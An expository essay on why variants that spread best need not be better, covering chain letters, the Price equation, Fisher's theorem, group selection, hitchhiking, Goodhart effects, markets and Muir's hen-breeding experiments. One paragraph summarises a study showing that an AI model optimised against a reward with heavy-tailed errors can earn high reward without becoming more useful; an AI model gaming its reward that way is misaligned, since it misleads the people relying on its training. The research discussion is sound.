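# Selection without value: why the variant that spreads best need not be better in any other way

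## What it means for a variant to spread, and for it to be good

Selection is the process by which one version of a thing becomes more common than its rivals because it leaves more copies. Charles Darwin used the idea to explain how species change, and it also applies to things that people or machines copy, such as stories, customs, research methods and computer programs. A version that spreads in this way is good at leaving copies, but it may or may not be good in any other respect, for the person who carries it or for anyone else.

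Chain letters are a simple case. Airminded's *Bad memes* (2007) reprints one from *The Spectator*, a British weekly, of May 1922. The recipient was to copy it out within 24 hours and send it to nine people. Great good luck would come to anyone who did, and bad luck to anyone who broke the chain. Apart from the instruction to copy and the reasons for obeying it, the letter contains almost nothing except a line about the American officer who supposedly started it.

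Letters like it were still circulating in the age of the photocopier. Bennett, Li and Ma (2003), in *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories*, reconstructed the family tree of 33 of them, dating from 1980 to 1995 and averaging about 2,000 characters. People would photocopy a letter until it was barely legible, and then, the researchers surmise, somebody would retype it and introduce mistakes. The 33 letters have 15 different titles and 25 names for the supposed original author. In most of the older ones, a General Welch "lost his life". In later ones he is Gene Welch and "lost his wife", and a later phrase has changed from "before his death" to "before her death", so that the story still makes sense. Unfamiliar names changed most, while the parts a letter needed to keep circulating did not change at all. Many other versions must have vanished when too many recipients broke the chain. All of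 this could have happened without any letter ever bringing anybody luck.

### The basic terms

Each competing version of the letter is a *variant*. *Copying* is any process that produces a new instance from an old one, such as photocopying, retyping, biological reproduction or imitation. *Inheritance* means that a copy resembles its source more than it resembles other instances picked at random. The geneticist Richard Lewontin named three conditions for evolution by natural selection, which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith quotes in *Evolution and Natural Selection*. There must be variation, the variation must be partly heritable, and different variants must leave different numbers of offspring. These conditions don't require genes or a struggle for existence, so they apply to chain letters as well as to finches.

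The *fitness* of a variant is the number of copies it can be expected to leave in a given environment. The word is not meant as praise. *Selection* occurs when differences in fitness change how common variants are. Suppose two letters are equally common, and recipients make an average of three copies of letter A and two of letter B. After one round, A makes up 60 per cent of the letters in circulation, and after ten rounds, more than 98 per cent. *Drift* is change caused by chance, as when a mailbag holding most of the copies of A is lost.

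Lewontin's conditions do not quite guarantee change. Godfrey-Smith imagines a population in which taller individuals have slightly more offspring than shorter ones, but the offspring of the tall are slightly shorter than their parents. The two effects can cancel, and average height then stays where it was. (The Price equation, an identity that splits change in an average into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect copying, keeps such effects apart.)

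The *selection criterion* is the feature or score that in fact decides which variants leave copies. For a farmer who breeds only from the hens that lay the most eggs, it is the egg count. For chain letters, it is whatever in the wording makes a recipient photocopy the letter. The words "in fact" are there because the person selecting may have something else in mind. If an employer wants to promote the most able staff but judges ability by how confidently people talk in meetings, the criterion is confident talk.

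### Why "survival of the fittest" is not empty

Opponents of Darwin's theory have long complained that its best-known slogan, "survival of the fittest", is a tautology. If the fittest are those that leave the most offspring, the slogan means only that those that leave the most offspring leave the most offspring. Biologists have sometimes talked about fitness this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fitness* cites C. H. Waddington, who in 1968 described the fittest individuals as those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation".

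The usual answer is that fitness is a disposition, like fragility. A glass can be fragile and never break. Likewise, an organism with an even chance of having no offspring or ten has an expected number of five, whichever happens. Two identical letters posted on the same day have the same fitness even if the post office loses one. On this reading, the slogan means that the fitter variant will probably leave more copies, though bad luck can prevent this. We still have to find out which features of a variant raise its expected number of copies, and in which environments.

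"Expected number of copies" needs care when numbers fluctuate. The same encyclopedia entry gives an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon. One organism and its descendants have two offspring each in every generation, while a rival line alternates between one and three. Both average two. After ten generations the steady line has 1,024 members (the entry prints 512, which is one doubling short) and the fluctuating line has 243, because growth multiplies and a poor generation reduces it by more than a good one increases it. The philosophers Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey therefore define fitness as the long-run rate of growth, averaged over all the ways a lineage might go. In Brandon's example, the rates are 2 per generation and about 1.73. Philosophers have not agreed on any formula of this kind. Godfrey-Smith thinks we can keep natural selection without expected numbers and speak only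 of the offspring that organisms actually have. That makes it hard to distinguish selection from drift, a distinction worth keeping when we ask whether a variant spread because of what it was like or by luck.

### Selection for a property, and selection of what comes with it

When a variant spreads, all its features spread with it, including those that did nothing to help. The philosopher Elliott Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, explains that there is *selection for* a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and *selection of* a trait when the individuals that have it are fitter on average, whatever the cause.

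His illustration, from a 1984 passage that the blog Hodges' Model (2017) reproduces, is a toy that belonged to his young son. A closed cylinder contains balls and a stack of discs with holes in them, large at the top and smaller further down. Shaking the cylinder sorts the balls by size, with the smallest at the bottom. The balls also come in different colours, as *From Toys to Games* describes. If all the smallest balls happen to be green, the bottom layer will be entirely green. There has then been selection of green balls, but the selection was for smallness, because a ball's colour doesn't affect how far it falls.

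Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, argued that natural selection does not supply this distinction. He thought that if two traits always occur together, only an agent with intentions or a law about which traits are fitter could make it true that selection was for one of them, and nature has neither. Sober replies that causes are enough. Biologists have good evidence that agricultural pests underwent selection for resistance to the insecticide DDT, and Fodor himself conceded that the mechanism of a sorting toy determines what it sorts for. Sober seems to have the stronger argument. Lewens's *The natures of selection* raises a more awkward objection, that there is no principled way to decide which features of a population count as contributors to fitness. This is a reason to specify, in each case, which variants were competing and in what surroundings.

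This distinction matters when a variant that spreads is also good. Its goodness may have caused the spread, or it may have come along with whatever did, like the green paint. If it only came along, the same selection can give a different result when goodness is distributed differently among the variants, as it would with a new batch of balls whose colours were mixed differently. Likewise, a bad feature may have helped the variant spread, or it may have come along with another feature that did.

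### Better by what standard

To call a variant "better" without qualification is to leave the sentence unfinished. One has to add a *standard of value*, the measure other than copying by which a variant counts as good or bad. Several are in common use:

- the carrier's welfare, which is how well life goes for the organism or person that has the variant;
- the group's output, which is what a flock, a firm or a community produces together;
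- truth, for things such as stories, beliefs and research findings;
- the interests of users, for products and services, including AI systems;
- the interests of everyone affected, whether or not they carry or use the variant.

The same variant can be good by one standard and bad by another. Resistance to DDT is good for the insect that has it and bad for the farmer. A comforting story may do its hearers some good even though it is false. R. A. Fisher showed that in a randomly mating population, where sons and daughters take the same resources to rear, selection favours parents who produce both in equal numbers. Yet one male can father many young, so a herd with more daughters could often grow faster. Selection therefore favours a ratio that is wasteful by the measure of group output.

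The chain letter fails by most of these standards. Its promises are false, copying it takes the carrier's time and perhaps causes some worry, and recipients as a group gain nothing. Someone could still defend it as a harmless amusement, but they would also be applying a standard of value.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A person who says that selection and value are different things may mean any of the following.

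1. Fitness does not mean value. To say that a variant leaves many copies is not yet to say anything about its worth.
2. Fitness and value often come apart in fact. Many variants that spread are worse than their rivals by some stated standard, or no better.
3. Selection tends to favour the bad.

"Fittest" and "best" would differ in meaning even if the fittest variant were always the best one, because it would still take an investigation to discover that. The claim that the fittest variant is often not the best needs support from a fair number of actual cases.

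Neither of these shows that selection tends to favour the bad. If fitness and value were completely unrelated and variants competed in pairs, the worse variant would win about half the time. There would be many genuine examples of bad variants spreading, even with no tendency in either direction. Writers also choose striking cases, so they are likely to pass over an animal whose good eyesight helps it both to live well and to leave young. Showing a tendency towards the bad would require either a fair sample of contests, including dull ones, or a mechanism by which the harm itself, or something closely tied to it, increases the number of copies. Such a mechanism may well operate in some settings, but then the claim should be limited to those settings. The same reasoning applies to the view that selection tends to favour the good.

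### Spencer, Huxley and Moore

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer introduced the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864. He distinguished the fit from the good, although he has a reputation for confusing them. When the theologian James Martineau restated the law as survival of the "better", Spencer objected in *Mr. Martineau On Evolution* (1872) that what is inferior, "humanly speaking", very often causes survival. He argued that size, strength and sagacity reduce fertility, so a species benefits from losing them if its way of life does not require them. He had chosen "fittest" because "better" would not cover parasites, his main example. Many parasites are degraded forms of higher types, and he believed that parasitic species outnumbered all other animal species put together.

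The word "fittest" still misled people. In an 1890 letter reproduced in *Huxley bites Spencer* (Carr, 2020), T. H. Huxley, the biologist and ally of Darwin, complained that many readers took it to mean "best" or "highest". He argued publicly in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics* that what is fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, the fittest plants might be lichens, diatoms and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. He also argued that we can't justify our moral feelings by pointing out that they evolved, because our immoral feelings evolved too, and the thief follows nature as much as the philanthropist does.

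Huxley then went much further, saying that virtue involves conduct that is "in all respects" opposed to what brings success in the struggle for existence. This is close to the claim that selection favours the bad, and his lichen example does not support it. If fitness depends on conditions, decent behaviour may be fit in some of them. Sober states one such condition for individuals who interact in pairs. Altruists will probably become more common when *r* > *c*/*b*, where *c* is what an altruist loses by an altruistic act, *b* is what the partner gains, and *r* measures how much more likely an altruist is than a selfish individual to have an altruist as a partner. If partners meet at random, *r* is zero and selfishness spreads. If individuals always meet their own kind, *r* is one and altruism spreads whenever the partner gains more than the altruist loses.

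Spencer thought that societies which respect equal liberty are happier, and that groups whose members have the right moral feelings tend to survive and spread. G. E. Moore attacked his ethics in *Naturalistic Ethics*, the second chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore wrote that survival of the fittest means "merely the survival of the fittest to survive". Spencer had argued that some kinds of conduct are more evolved than others, and then claimed that the more evolved kinds "gain ethical sanction", as if being more evolved were the same as being better. This is an example of what Moore called the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of identifying goodness with some natural property.

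Moore admitted that Spencer elsewhere took a different view, that conduct favourable to life is good only if life brings more pleasure than pain. But Moore argued that even if pleasure is the only good, a small quantity of intensely happy life might contain more of it than a vast quantity of life barely worth living. Life could therefore be pleasant on balance without more life always being better. Moore also allowed that one can believe without any fallacy that evolution has in fact been progress. But to know this, one must first work out what is good and then compare, so evolution itself adds little to the judgment.

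It is doubtful that Moore was fair to Spencer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Herbert Spencer* holds that he was not, and presents Spencer as a liberal utilitarian. Spencer told John Stuart Mill in a letter that happiness was the ultimate end, and he used evolution to explain how people acquire the moral intuitions that promote it. On that reading, Spencer had a standard of value separate from survival, and his hopeful theory of how the two are connected was a factual claim that could be wrong.

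Moore's charge rests on his view that goodness is simple and unanalysable, which anyone who defines goodness in natural terms can reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes that he brought the charge against hedonists such as Jeremy Bentham as well as against evolutionary ethicists. A hedonist can answer that "good" just means "pleasant on balance" and that Moore has assumed the opposite. But this reply doesn't connect fitness to value, because pleasure and number of copies are different natural quantities, and whether they go together is an empirical question. Fitness and value coincide by definition only for a naturalist who defines the good as whatever leaves the most copies. That definition would also imply that whatever AI wins deserves to win. Someone can hold it consistently, but they must then agree that the best chain letter is the one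 that the most people copied, and that red snow is better than an oak wood once the climate has turned cold enough.

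## What the mathematics of selection guarantees

Whether the variants that leave the most copies are also the most valuable depends on the *covariance* of fitness and value, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. It is positive if variants with above-average fitness tend to have above-average value, and negative if they tend to have below-average value. Algebra can show that the answer depends on this covariance, but can't settle the answer itself.

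### The Price equation

George Price published the Price equation in 1970. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, stresses that it holds for any property we can measure, so we can apply it to a value *v*, scored by any standard we choose.

Suppose variant *i* makes up a share qᵢ of the population, and each of its members leaves wᵢ copies and has value vᵢ. Average fitness is w̄ = Σqᵢwᵢ and average value is v̄ = Σqᵢvᵢ, where Σ means the sum over all variants. The copies then replace the originals.

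1. Copies of variant *i* make up a share qᵢwᵢ/w̄ of the new population.
2. Copies may differ from their originals, so let their average value be vᵢ + Δvᵢ.
3. The new average value is Σqᵢ(wᵢ/w̄)(vᵢ + Δvᵢ).
4. Subtracting the old average gives the change: Δv̄ = (Σqᵢwᵢvᵢ − w̄v̄)/w̄ + (ΣqᵢwᵢΔvᵢ)/w̄.

The first bracket is the definition of the covariance of fitness and value. The second is the average change in value during copying, with each variant weighted by its fitness. This gives the usual form:

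Δv̄ = Cov(w, v)/w̄ + E(wΔv)/w̄

The first term is the change due to selection, and the second is the change due to imperfect copying. If copies are exact, the second term is zero, and average value rises only if value covaries positively with fitness.

Take two equally common variants, A and B, which leave 3 and 2 exact copies. The table gives them two different sets of values.

| | Copies left | Value, first case | Value, second case |
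|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Variant B | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Average before copying | 2.5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Average after copying | 2.6 | 4.4 | 1.6 |

In the first case the covariance is (3×2 + 2×8)/2 − 2.5×5 = −1.5, and dividing by 2.5 gives the fall of 0.6. In the second case the covariance is 0.25, so average value rises by 0.1. The copy counts are the same in both cases, so someone who knew only those counts could not tell whether the population was getting better or worse.

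Imperfect copying can reverse the result. If every copy in the second case has a value 0.2 lower than its original's, selection still adds 0.1, but the average falls to 1.4. Animal and plant breeders allow for something similar when they multiply the advantage of the chosen parents by its heritability, the fraction that passes to the offspring. If the parents are 10 centimetres taller than average and heritability is 0.4, the offspring will be about 4 centimetres taller than average.

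The selection term also equals the correlation between fitness and value, multiplied by the standard deviation of value and by the standard deviation of fitness divided by mean fitness. Selection therefore changes average value little when all variants are about equally valuable or leave about equally many copies.

Price's equation follows from definitions, so it predicts nothing by itself. In 2012, Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's advice to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner (2020) replies in *Price's equation made clear* that a child learning the game needs to be told this. He is right when it comes to value, because many people have assumed that a high copy count is enough to show that a variant is better in other ways.

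The covariance between a trait and fitness equals the variance of the trait times a slope (how much fitness rises, on a straight-line fit, for each extra unit of the trait), but that slope need not be the trait's effect on fitness. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen (2025) simulated 27,500 parents with genetic scores *p* between 0 and 1, whose expected number of offspring was 1 + p². The true coefficient on *p* itself was zero, yet the straight-line fit put it at 0.984, and the Price equation still held exactly. When a straight line is the wrong model, its slope also depends on which parents happen to be in the population. We can therefore conclude from a positive covariance between value and fitness that selection is raising average value now, but not that value causes the copying or that the covariance will stay positive once the population has changed.

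### Fisher's theorem and its conditions

One quantity, fitness itself, always covaries positively with fitness. If we put *w* in place of *v*, the covariance becomes the variance of fitness, which can't be negative. With exact copying and constant fitnesses, average fitness therefore rises by Var(w)/w̄ in each generation until only the fittest variant is left. In the example above, the variance is 0.25 and the average fitness is 2.5, which gives the observed rise of 0.1.

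This is a simple version of R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", published in 1930. Fisher compared the theorem to the second law of thermodynamics, as Price (1972) recalls in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*. Fisher equated the rate of increase in fitness with the variance in fitness, without dividing by average fitness. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) explains that this is correct for an instantaneous rate of change when fitness means a continuous growth rate, but that the division is needed when we count offspring over a whole generation. Fisher also used only the *additive genetic* variance, the part that comes from adding up the average effects of single genes. Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes, so parents do not reliably pass on advantages that depend on a particular combination.

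Fisher's fundamental theorem covers only the part of the change in a population's average fitness that comes from selection altering how common each gene is, while the average effect of each gene stays the same. For decades, biologists took it to mean that average fitness always increases. When they found simple models in which average fitness falls, many concluded that Fisher had been wrong, but Price showed that Fisher had made only the narrower claim. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) reports that Fisher himself protested in 1941 that he had never written about the evolution of average fitness.

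Fisher did in fact give a formula for the total, ten pages after the theorem. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, writes it as

dM/dt = W − D − M/C

where M is average fitness and W is the additive genetic variance. D is the rate at which the environment deteriorates, and M/C represents the effect of crowding as the population grows. Average fitness falls whenever D and M/C together exceed W. Fisher expected the main cause of deterioration to be evolution in other species, more than the climate, as *Host–parasite coevolution* quotes him. A hare may be faster than its grandparents and still leave no more young, because the foxes are faster too.

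So average fitness is certain to rise only if copying is faithful, the surroundings do not get worse, no variant's fitness depends on what else is common, and the advantage does not lie in combinations of genes that reproduction breaks up. Grafen reports that most mathematical population geneticists now accept the theorem as true but doubt that Fisher's partial change has much biological meaning. He and Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, defend it because it shows the direction of selection. Traits that raise an individual's own fitness tend to spread, even when the population as a whole does worse. Neither side claims that selection must raise average fitness overall, and the theorem does not guarantee a rise in welfare, truth or anything else that we might put in place of *w*.

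### When fitness depends on what is common

*Frequency dependence* means that a variant's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are. Suppose that a share *p* of a population are cooperators and the rest are defectors. Each cooperator gives up one copy of itself to produce something that benefits everybody, so that cooperators leave 1 + 3p copies and defectors leave 2 + 3p. Defectors always leave one more, whatever *p* is. But the population average is

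p(1 + 3p) + (1 − p)(2 + 3p) = 2 + 2p

and this is highest when everyone cooperates.

In a population that starts with 90 per cent cooperators, each cooperator leaves 3.7 copies, each defector leaves 4.7, and the average is 3.8. One generation later, the cooperators' share is 87.6 per cent and the average is about 3.75. Fisher's theorem accounts for this fall. If each type's fitness had stayed the same, the greater share of defectors would have raised the average by 0.024. But having fewer cooperators lowers everyone's fitness by 0.071, so the average falls by 0.047. After ten generations, only about 35 per cent cooperate and the average is 2.7. After eighteen, fewer than one in a hundred cooperate. The average ends at 2, a little over half its starting value, although selection favoured the fitter variant in every generation.

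Gardner illustrates Fisher's theorem with the same kind of case, in which individuals gain by being selfish but the resulting decline in their social environment outweighs their gain. We can then still use variance in fitness to find how fast the mix of variants is changing, but not how fast the population is improving. Baez (2021), in *The fundamental theorem of natural selection*, proves a result of this kind for cases where each type's fitness is any continuous function of the numbers of all types.

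Frequency dependence doesn't have to do harm. Suppose that contributors make a net gain from contributing, so that they leave 2 + 3p copies and the others leave 1 + 3p. The average is now 1 + 4p, and selection raises it from just over 1 to 5 as contributors become universal. Others receive the same benefit in both models, but the models differ in whether a contributor leaves more or fewer copies than a neighbour who doesn't contribute.

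### Selection within and between groups

In the first of these models everyone shares equally in what the cooperators produce. If the population is divided into groups and each group keeps its own benefits, cooperators can gain from being together. The Price equation handles this by splitting the covariance in two. With exact copying and groups of equal size,

Δv̄ = [Cov(W, V) + average of Cov(w, v) within each group]/w̄

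where W and V are the average fitness and average value of each group. The first covariance measures selection between groups, and the second measures selection within them.

Suppose the original rule applies separately within two groups of ten, the first with nine cooperators and the second with one. In the first group, each cooperator leaves 3.7 copies and the defector leaves 4.7. In the second, the cooperator leaves 1.3 and each defector leaves 2.3. The share of cooperators falls in both groups, from 90 to 87.6 per cent in the first and from 10 to 5.9 per cent in the second. In the whole population it rises from 50 to 57.7 per cent, because the first group leaves 38 copies in total and the second leaves 22. For the trait of cooperating, the between-group covariance is 0.32 and the within-group covariance is −0.09. Dividing their sum, 0.23, by the average fitness of 3 gives the rise of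 7.7 percentage points.

Cooperation spreads under this rule if more than a third of the variance in cooperating lies between groups. This is Sober's condition *r* > *c*/*b*, with a cost of 1, a benefit of 3 and *r* equal to the between-group share of the variance. In the example that share is 64 per cent, but it won't stay high if the two groups only grow and never mix, because defectors eventually take over both and the differences between them disappear. Cooperation lasts only if something keeps bringing cooperators together, such as offspring staying near their parents or members choosing their company.

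Biologists argued for decades about whether altruism evolves through selection between groups or through the help that relatives give one another. Gardner maintains that the two accounts divide the same covariance in different ways, so the debate was "largely over nothing". Van Veelen grants that the usual formulas are always true but argues that a richer formula may be needed to describe what is happening when fitness effects are not simply additive. Neither view gives a reason to expect one of the two terms always to be larger, and experiments with caged hens bred by the group and with bacteria that cheat their neighbours have found examples of both.

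Selection between groups also has its own criterion, the number of copies a group leaves. In the example, the group with the higher output leaves more copies because the model assumes it does. A group that grew by robbing its neighbours would contribute to the between-group covariance in the same way. If the value *v* is the welfare of everybody affected, we have to measure its covariance with group fitness as well.

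### Hitchhiking and survival of the flattest

A harmful variant can spread even if none of its own effects help it get copied. Genes that lie close together on a chromosome are usually inherited together, so when a gene spreads because it is useful, harmful variants near it can spread too. John Maynard Smith and John Haigh named this *hitchhiking* in 1974. Similarly, the green balls in Sober's sorting toy reach the bottom only because they are also the smallest.

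Frank gives the Price equation for a trait *z* in a population where another trait, *y*, also affects fitness. With exact copying,

w̄Δz̄ = β₁Var(z) + β₂Cov(y, z)

where β₁ is the effect of *z* on fitness with *y* held constant, and β₂ is the effect of *y* with *z* held constant. Suppose that *z* reduces fitness by 0.02 and *y* increases it by 0.10. If the same individuals always carry both, Cov(y, z) equals Var(z), and *z* spreads as though it were worth 0.08. Sexual reproduction gradually separates the two by exchanging stretches of chromosome, which geneticists call recombination. Once the covariance has fallen below a fifth of the variance of *z*, the harmful trait starts to decline. Where there is little or no recombination, as on most of the Y chromosome, it may become universal first. The same goes for anything that people copy whole. A cookbook that sells because of one excellent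 recipe also spreads its bad ones, until somebody reprints the good recipe separately.

Copying errors can decide which variant succeeds. One variant might leave ten offspring, half of which have mutations that prevent them from reproducing, while its rival leaves only six, 95 per cent of which are as good as the parent. On average, the first leaves 5 working offspring and the second 5.7. If the two start out equally common, the second will outnumber the first by 3.7 to 1 after ten generations. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest" because they picture fitness as height on a landscape where similar genotypes lie close together. The first variant is on a tall, narrow peak, where most mutations reduce fitness, and the second is on a lower plateau.

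Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reviews this biological theory before turning to machines. For a smooth, bell-shaped peak, the population's long-run growth factor is the height of the peak multiplied by

[2/(2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)

where *d* is the number of dimensions in which genotypes vary and ν is the squared ratio of the size of mutations to the width of the peak. In ten dimensions, if mutations are as wide as the peak (ν = 1), the population grows at less than 1 per cent of the rate at the summit. On a peak ten times as broad (ν = 0.01) it grows at about 61 per cent. The broad peak would therefore win against a distant narrow one seventy times as high. Harris reports that experiments on evolving viruses have confirmed the basic prediction.

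The rule that the fittest variant wins still holds if we count only offspring that work, since the second variant is then fitter. Either way, a variant that is valuable only when copied exactly is at a disadvantage wherever copying is inaccurate. For example, a mediocre recipe that tolerates rough measuring may well outlast a superb one that needs exact amounts.

### Selecting by an imperfect criterion

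Selection can do a good deal of good even when its criterion is only loosely connected with value. This follows from much the same mathematics as the earlier examples, in which selection mostly failed to produce what people value.

Suppose an employer tests 1,000 applicants and hires the one with the highest score. Scores and ability jointly follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.3. This correlation is weak, since differences in score account for only 9 per cent of the variance in ability. Someone whose score is *x* standard deviations above average has an expected ability 0.3*x* standard deviations above average. (A standard deviation measures spread, and about one person in six is more than one standard deviation above average.) The highest of 1,000 scores is on average 3.24 standard deviations above average, so the expected ability of the person hired is about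 0.97 standard deviations above average, while that of an applicant picked at random is average.

Choosing directly by ability would have achieved 3.24, so using the test gives less than a third of the possible gain. That is still a lot for such a poor test, and choosing from more candidates increases the gain. The best of ten scores 1.54 and has an expected ability of 0.46, while the best of a million scores about 4.86 and has an expected ability of 1.46. In this model, further selection never does harm. If the correlation were −0.3, all these gains would be losses of the same size.

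These results depend on the relation between score and value staying linear even at the highest scores. Suppose instead that value rises with the score at first and then falls, as a dog's health might if breeders kept choosing the shortest muzzles. Let value be x − x²/4, which peaks at a score of 2. Over the whole population, the correlation between score and value is 0.94, far higher than in the first example. The average value is −0.25. The best of 100 by score has an expected value of 0.89, but the best of 1,000 has only 0.58, and the best of a million about −1.1, which is well below average. Nearly everyone in the population scores under 2, where value rises with score, so the overall correlation is almost no guide to value at the extremes that strong selection reaches.

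Large errors in the criterion are another danger. Suppose 99% of candidates are scored at their true value, but a fault adds a random bonus of up to 1,000 points to the other 1%. True values are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. Among ten candidates there is usually no fault, and the winner's expected value is about 1.4. Among a thousand there will be about ten faults, and the winner will almost certainly be the candidate with the largest bonus, whose expected value is zero, no better than a candidate picked at random.

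*Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), proves a general result of this kind for reinforcement learning, in which an AI model is adjusted to earn a higher reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In the paper, the reward is the sum of true usefulness and an error, and a penalty discourages the model from moving too far from its starting point. If usefulness and error are independent and both *light-tailed*, with extreme values about as rare as in a normal distribution, relaxing the penalty makes the model more and more useful. If the error is *heavy-tailed*, with extreme values much more common, as they are for the sizes of cities or fortunes, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than when it started. The paper also reports that the errors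 of some actual reward models were consistent with light tails, so not every imperfect criterion leads to this failure.

### Markets and accurate beliefs

Economists have long relied on the argument that competition selects for good decisions. Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, pointed out that firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever their managers intended. Milton Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, drew the stronger conclusion that economists may treat surviving firms as if they maximised profit. Alchian was more careful, noting that a firm needs only to do better than its actual rivals and may owe its profits to luck.

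Financial markets allow a precise version of the argument. The variants are traders' beliefs, a trader's share of total wealth replaces the number of copies, and the standard of value is accuracy. Lawrence Blume and David Easley (1992), in *Evolution and Market Behavior*, studied traders who repeatedly divide their savings among assets that pay off in different circumstances. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and all traders save the same fraction of their wealth. Anna puts 60 per cent of her savings on heads and 40 per cent on tails, while Ben puts 80 per cent on heads and 20 per cent on tails. Each head multiplies the ratio of Anna's wealth to Ben's by 60/80, or 0.75, and each tail multiplies it by 40/20, or 2. Over many rounds the ratio grows by about 11 per cent a round, so if they start with equal wealth, Anna will typically be some 35,000 times as rich as Ben after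 a hundred rounds.

Here the market selects the accurate trader, but only because Anna bets in proportion to what she believes. Selection depends on how traders bet. Someone who knows the true chance of heads but enjoys risk, and so puts 90 per cent on heads, will lose out to someone who wrongly thinks the chance is 70 per cent and bets accordingly.

Alvaro Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, removed this difficulty by letting traders choose how much to save as well as what to buy. He assumed complete markets, in which people can trade on every possible event. Among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately then survive, and the wealth share of those whose predictions stay inaccurate shrinks towards zero, whatever their attitudes to risk. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result and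 showed how far greater patience can make up for less accurate beliefs. A trader's long-run prospects depend on a score, which is the logarithm of the discount factor (the weight given to the next period's wellbeing relative to this one's) minus a measure of error in beliefs. In the coin example, believing in 70 per cent heads lowers the score by 0.023. A trader with that belief and a discount factor of 0.98 will eventually own almost everything when competing with someone who knows the true odds but has a discount factor of 0.95.

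Losing out in this way need not be a misfortune, since the impatient trader preferred to spend early and did so. Blume and Easley also found that incomplete markets can fail to select for accurate beliefs, for instance because a mistaken trader saves more than a well-informed one.

*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann, 1991) describes overconfident traders who can come to dominate a market. They underestimate risk, so they hold more of the risky assets, which pay more on average. The model assumes that these traders are too few to affect prices, so the later theorems, in which prices depend on everyone's bets, don't apply to it. A simplified example shows how underestimating risk can make an investor richer. Suppose that shares return 6 per cent a year more than a safe asset, with a standard deviation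 of 20 per cent, and that a cautious investor who knows these figures keeps half her wealth in shares. An equally cautious investor who thinks the variance is half as large puts all his wealth in shares. Her wealth grows about 2.5 percentage points a year faster than the safe asset, and his about 4 points faster. After a century, he will typically be more than four times as rich as she is, but he will have taken twice the risk he would have accepted if he had known the true variance. If he had thought the variance was a tenth of its true size, he would have borrowed to hold five times his wealth in shares, and would almost certainly have been ruined.

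## Breeding and laboratory experiments

Breeders and laboratory scientists can make selection between groups stronger or weaker than selection within them, then measure the results, such as how many hens die or how many bacteria survive. They can also follow one harmful variant through many generations and work out what makes it spread.

### Hens selected by the cage

Laying hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes to death. To limit the harm, egg producers trim the birds' beaks, which Ian Duncan of the University of Guelph calls very painful in *Kinder, Gentler Hens For the '90s* (The Christian Science Monitor). Breeding from the best individual layers does not stop the pecking, because a hen's own egg count leaves out the eggs her victims would have laid. If bullying gets a hen more food, this breeding may even favor bullies.

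In 1982 William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, began an experiment with a different selection criterion, which he reported in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996). He put the daughters of each cock together in one cage, so cage-mates were at least half-sisters. He then bred from the whole family or from none of it, depending on how well its members survived and laid. For comparison he kept an unselected flock with about as many breeders, in one-bird cages. Yearly mortality in the selected line fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth, and most other measures improved.

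| Selected line, yearly figures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per living hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Total weight of eggs per hen | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

"Eggs per hen housed" is the number of eggs laid divided by the number of hens that started the year, including those that died. Longer life alone would have raised it to about 181 (348 days at the old rate of laying), so well over half of the improvement came from hens living longer. Most of the gain in survival had come by the third generation, and Muir was surprised by how fast this happened.

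These figures compare earlier and later generations of the same line, though some press accounts misreport them as a comparison between selected hens and a control. The 1996 paper describes one selected line and one unselected flock, but other retellings alter this design. The magazine *Purdue Alumnus* describes Muir filling one cage with nine hens from a productive group and another with nine star layers, and ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* describes him selecting hens "in two different ways".

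Mortality in the control flock was 9.1 per cent among unselected hens caged alone, where no other bird could peck them. By the sixth generation, the selected hens were surviving as well as this in shared cages. But we can't tell from the control flock how unselected hens would have fared in shared cages that year. Better feed or less disease could in principle have saved some of the selected hens.

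In a later companion paper, Craig and Muir (1996) compared three stocks of hens with untrimmed beaks in 12-hen cages. The stocks were the selected line after seven generations, the control flock it came from, and a commercial strain. Durham (2009), in *Breeding Gentler Laying Hens that Still Produce Eggs to Industry Standard*, reports mortality in communal cages of 20 per cent for a selected line, 54 per cent for a control line and 89 per cent for a commercial line. The selected hens also laid more eggs than either of the others under the same conditions.

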